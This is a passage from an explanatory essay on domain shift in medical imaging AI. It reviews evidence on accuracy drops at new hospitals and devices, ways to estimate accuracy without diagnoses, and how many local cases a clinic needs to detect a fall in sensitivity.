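*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) used microscope slides of six kinds of cancer, which many hospitals had sent to one American archive. The researchers trained networks to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, using two kinds of three-fold cross-validation. The first mixed the hospitals at random, and the second kept all the slides from each hospital in the same fold. To stop one fold in the second kind from getting most of the positive cases, a program searched for the assignment of hospitals that balanced the folds best.

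Keeping each hospital's data in the same fold lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. The networks could no longer detect 20 of the 56 features they had predicted with random folds. The AUROC for a breast cancer patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, because ancestry varied between hospitals and the networks had learned the hospitals' staining and scanning. Features that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade, changed little. Comparing the two kinds of fold therefore showed which predictions depended on the hospital.

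Alanazi and Alsharif (2026), in *Domain Shift in Breast DCE-MRI Tumor Segmentation*, found a larger drop when a network outlined breast tumours on MRI scans from three groups of centres. They compared the network's outlines with an expert's using the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. The score was about 0.68 when they mixed the centres at random and about 0.45 on centres left out of training. They used the same number of training and test cases for every held-out centre, so the amount of data doesn't explain differences between centres. Some of the drop could still come from training on two groups of centres instead of three.

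Most teams in the 2024 ECG Challenge had only one source of images, the drawings made by ECG-Image-Kit, so they would have had to make a second one before using this method. Shang and colleagues made theirs with 50 real scans, and their score on these came within 0.2 dB of the hidden result.

Testing on phone photos would have taken as little work. In the Norwegian hospital's test, scores on one phone's photos had a standard deviation of 4.65 dB, so the average over photos of 20 different ECGs would have a 95% margin of error of about 2 dB. That is small enough to detect the drop of roughly 6 dB that the winning team's later entry showed between scans and phone photos of clean paper.

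### How large the drop usually is

Reviews of published studies give a rough idea of what to expect at a new hospital. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, by Yu, Mohajer and Eng, compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms from 83 studies. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, more than 80% did worse on external data, and 24% lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the reviewers defined as a substantial drop. About half lost at least 0.05.

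Based on these figures, a developer could assume a loss of about 0.05 until a test shows otherwise. But the figures may not be typical of all models, because most developers never run such a test. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 papers published from 2015 to 2019, found external validation in only 77. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found it in 40 of 213 studies. Most of those 40 used another public dataset, sometimes a different year's edition of the training dataset, and few used data from several independent hospitals.

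Some models do as well or better on external data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* reviewed models for an eye cancer and found three external validations. The AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in one, rose slightly in another and hardly fell in the third. The reviewers suggest that the large rise may reflect a difference between the patient groups. An easier set of patients can hide a drop caused by the equipment, and a harder set can exaggerate it.

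These reviews mostly describe what happens when the hospital changes, so developers can't use them to predict the effect of changing the camera. Even the phone-photo studies of chest X-rays found losses ranging from 0.016 to about 0.09.

### What competition rankings can predict

Competitions test many models on the same hidden images, but a high rank may reflect luck or tuning. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) examined eight Kaggle contests on medical imaging. In most of them, the winner's lead over other strong entries was smaller than the usual difference between an entry's scores on the public and private test sets. The winner of such a contest may be no better on new patients than an entry many places below it.

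The private set shows whether a team has tuned its model to the public images. As with the *Paper to Pulse* digitizer, it doesn't show how much the score would drop on images from new sources if both sets come from the same hospitals and devices. An organiser could measure some of that drop by filling the private set with images from a device that wasn't used for the public set.

### Does the best model on old images stay the best?

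A validation score that overstates accuracy on new images may still help a developer pick the right model. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence for this. The researchers plotted hundreds of models by their accuracy on familiar images and on shifted ones, such as newly collected photographs or satellite pictures from later years. After they rescaled the axes, the models often lay close to a straight line. Nearly every model was less accurate on the shifted images, but the models that did better on familiar images usually did better on the shifted ones too. Recht and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set.

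The pattern was weaker for some kinds of artificial image damage and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on different features of the Camelyon17 slides. Over part of the range of scores, the networks that did better on the training hospitals did worse on the new one. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because those studies compared models that had all learned in similar ways.

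Shortcuts would explain both results. A model that relies only on signs of disease might be right 85% of the time at every hospital, while one that also uses the hospital's stain might be right 95% of the time at familiar hospitals but 60% elsewhere. The second model would score higher in validation at the familiar hospitals and be chosen. The ranking is more likely to stay the same at new hospitals if neither model can gain from a shortcut or both use it equally.

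The medical evidence suggests that large differences in validation score predict performance on new data better than small ones do. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* compared nine neural networks that detect murmurs in heart sound recordings. Their AUROCs in cross-validation were all between about 0.82 and 0.90, but their results on two external datasets varied widely. Two simpler models, which had scored only 0.67 and 0.69 in cross-validation, fell to 0.31 and 0.32 on one external dataset, where they ranked healthy patients above sick ones more often than not. Cross-validation scores were therefore enough to identify the two weak models, but not to predict how the nine neural networks would rank on external data.

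Validation scores for ECG digitizers were also only loosely related to scores on hidden scans. For the seven 2024 teams that published a score on their own drawings, including the winner, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. Seven teams are too few to rule out chance, and each used different drawings. Cross-validation also ranked two of the winning team's three models in the wrong order. Validation scores are a reasonable way to discard poor models, but images from the new source are a better way to choose among the rest.

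### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

A clinic can often collect new photos long before anyone has checked the diagnoses. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate a model's accuracy from such photos. The method uses the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any diagnosis.

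Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 validation images right. The developer finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on exactly 900 of those images, say 0.70. The model then classifies 500 unlabelled phone photos from the clinic. If its confidence exceeds 0.70 on 350 of them, its estimated accuracy on the clinic's photos is 350/500, or 70%.

The method assumes that the share of images above the threshold still matches the share of correct answers. This is plausible when poor lighting reduces a model's confidence and accuracy at about the same rate. It fails when the model is wrong but confident. The COVID-19 networks in the swapped test probably recognised the collections as easily as before, so their confidence would have stayed high while most of their answers were wrong. Confidence also poorly predicted which photos of a skin condition a model had classified correctly.

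Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every kind of shift. Two clinics could send the same pictures but have different correct diagnoses for them, and any method that uses only the pictures must give both clinics the same estimate. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* describes a way to estimate accuracy on outside data by measuring how far a model can exploit traces of how the development data were acquired. This may correct for a shortcut in the development data, but it can't account for a kind of glare that appears in none of those images.

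Label-free estimates are therefore more useful for warning that accuracy may have dropped than for predicting accuracy. A fall in the estimate from 90% to 70% is a good reason to check some diagnoses, but skipping the check isn't justified just because the estimate stays at 90%.

### What a hundred local cases can show

Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients who have a disease, and the model finds 90 of them. The standard error of that sensitivity is

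√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 6 percentage points. If the developer promised 90%, a local result of 84% or lower would be a warning, since chance would produce one only about 4% of the time.

| True sensitivity at the clinic | Chance that 100 diseased cases give 84% or lower |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 87% | less than 25% |
| 80% | 87% |

The test would usually reveal a fall to 80% but would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall to 87%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the smaller fall, the clinic would need about 840 diseased cases. If 5% of its patients have the disease, it would have to test nearly 17,000 people, compared with 2,000 for the first test.

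The clinic can sometimes use fewer cases if it tests the model on both the digital file and a photo of each patient's image. Suppose that, among 200 diseased patients, the model finds six only in the file and none only in the photo. Sensitivity falls by just 3 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a result this one-sided only about 3% of the time. Testing both versions helps less when results change in both directions, as they did when tuberculosis software read photographed film.

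A clinic also needs healthy patients in the test to measure false alarms. It needs to count the photos the model rejects separately, because otherwise the model could reach 90% by rejecting the difficult cases.

### No test set covers every clinic

Some developers may object that these tests can never be complete. Leaving each of four phones out of training in turn doesn't show how a model will perform on photos from a fifth, and there will always be another printer, room or messaging app. DeGrave and colleagues add that even a good external result can come from a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at old ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a model that relies on it will pass the external test.

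The objection holds for general claims, since a developer who has tested four phones should not promise that a model works on every phone. But a clinic only needs to know how the model performs on photos of its own paper, taken with its own phones in its own rooms. Howard and colleagues recommend this kind of check, with new patients at individual institutions, when the outcome varies a lot between hospitals. They say it may be necessary even for models that have passed external validation.

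Staged release lets a clinic make that check without exposing all its patients to an untested model. At first, the model analyzes photos in the background while staff diagnose patients without using its answers. If it does well enough, staff can see its results but still read every image themselves. The clinic lets the model clear patients alone only after both stages, perhaps starting with photos from the phone on which it did best.

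The clinic can catch a severe failure before it has collected 100 diseased cases. It could decide in advance to stop if the model misses six or more of the first 20. A model with 90% sensitivity would trigger that rule by chance about 1% of the time, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 60% would trigger it 87% of the time. The clinic would usually need the larger test to detect a fall to 80%.

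A small clinic that sees ten people with the disease a year would need a decade to collect 100 cases. It could pool its results with clinics that use the same phone and printer, or photograph archived films and printouts whose diagnoses are already known. Archived cases would test the camera and the room within days, but staff working through old printouts may take better photos than they would with a patient waiting.
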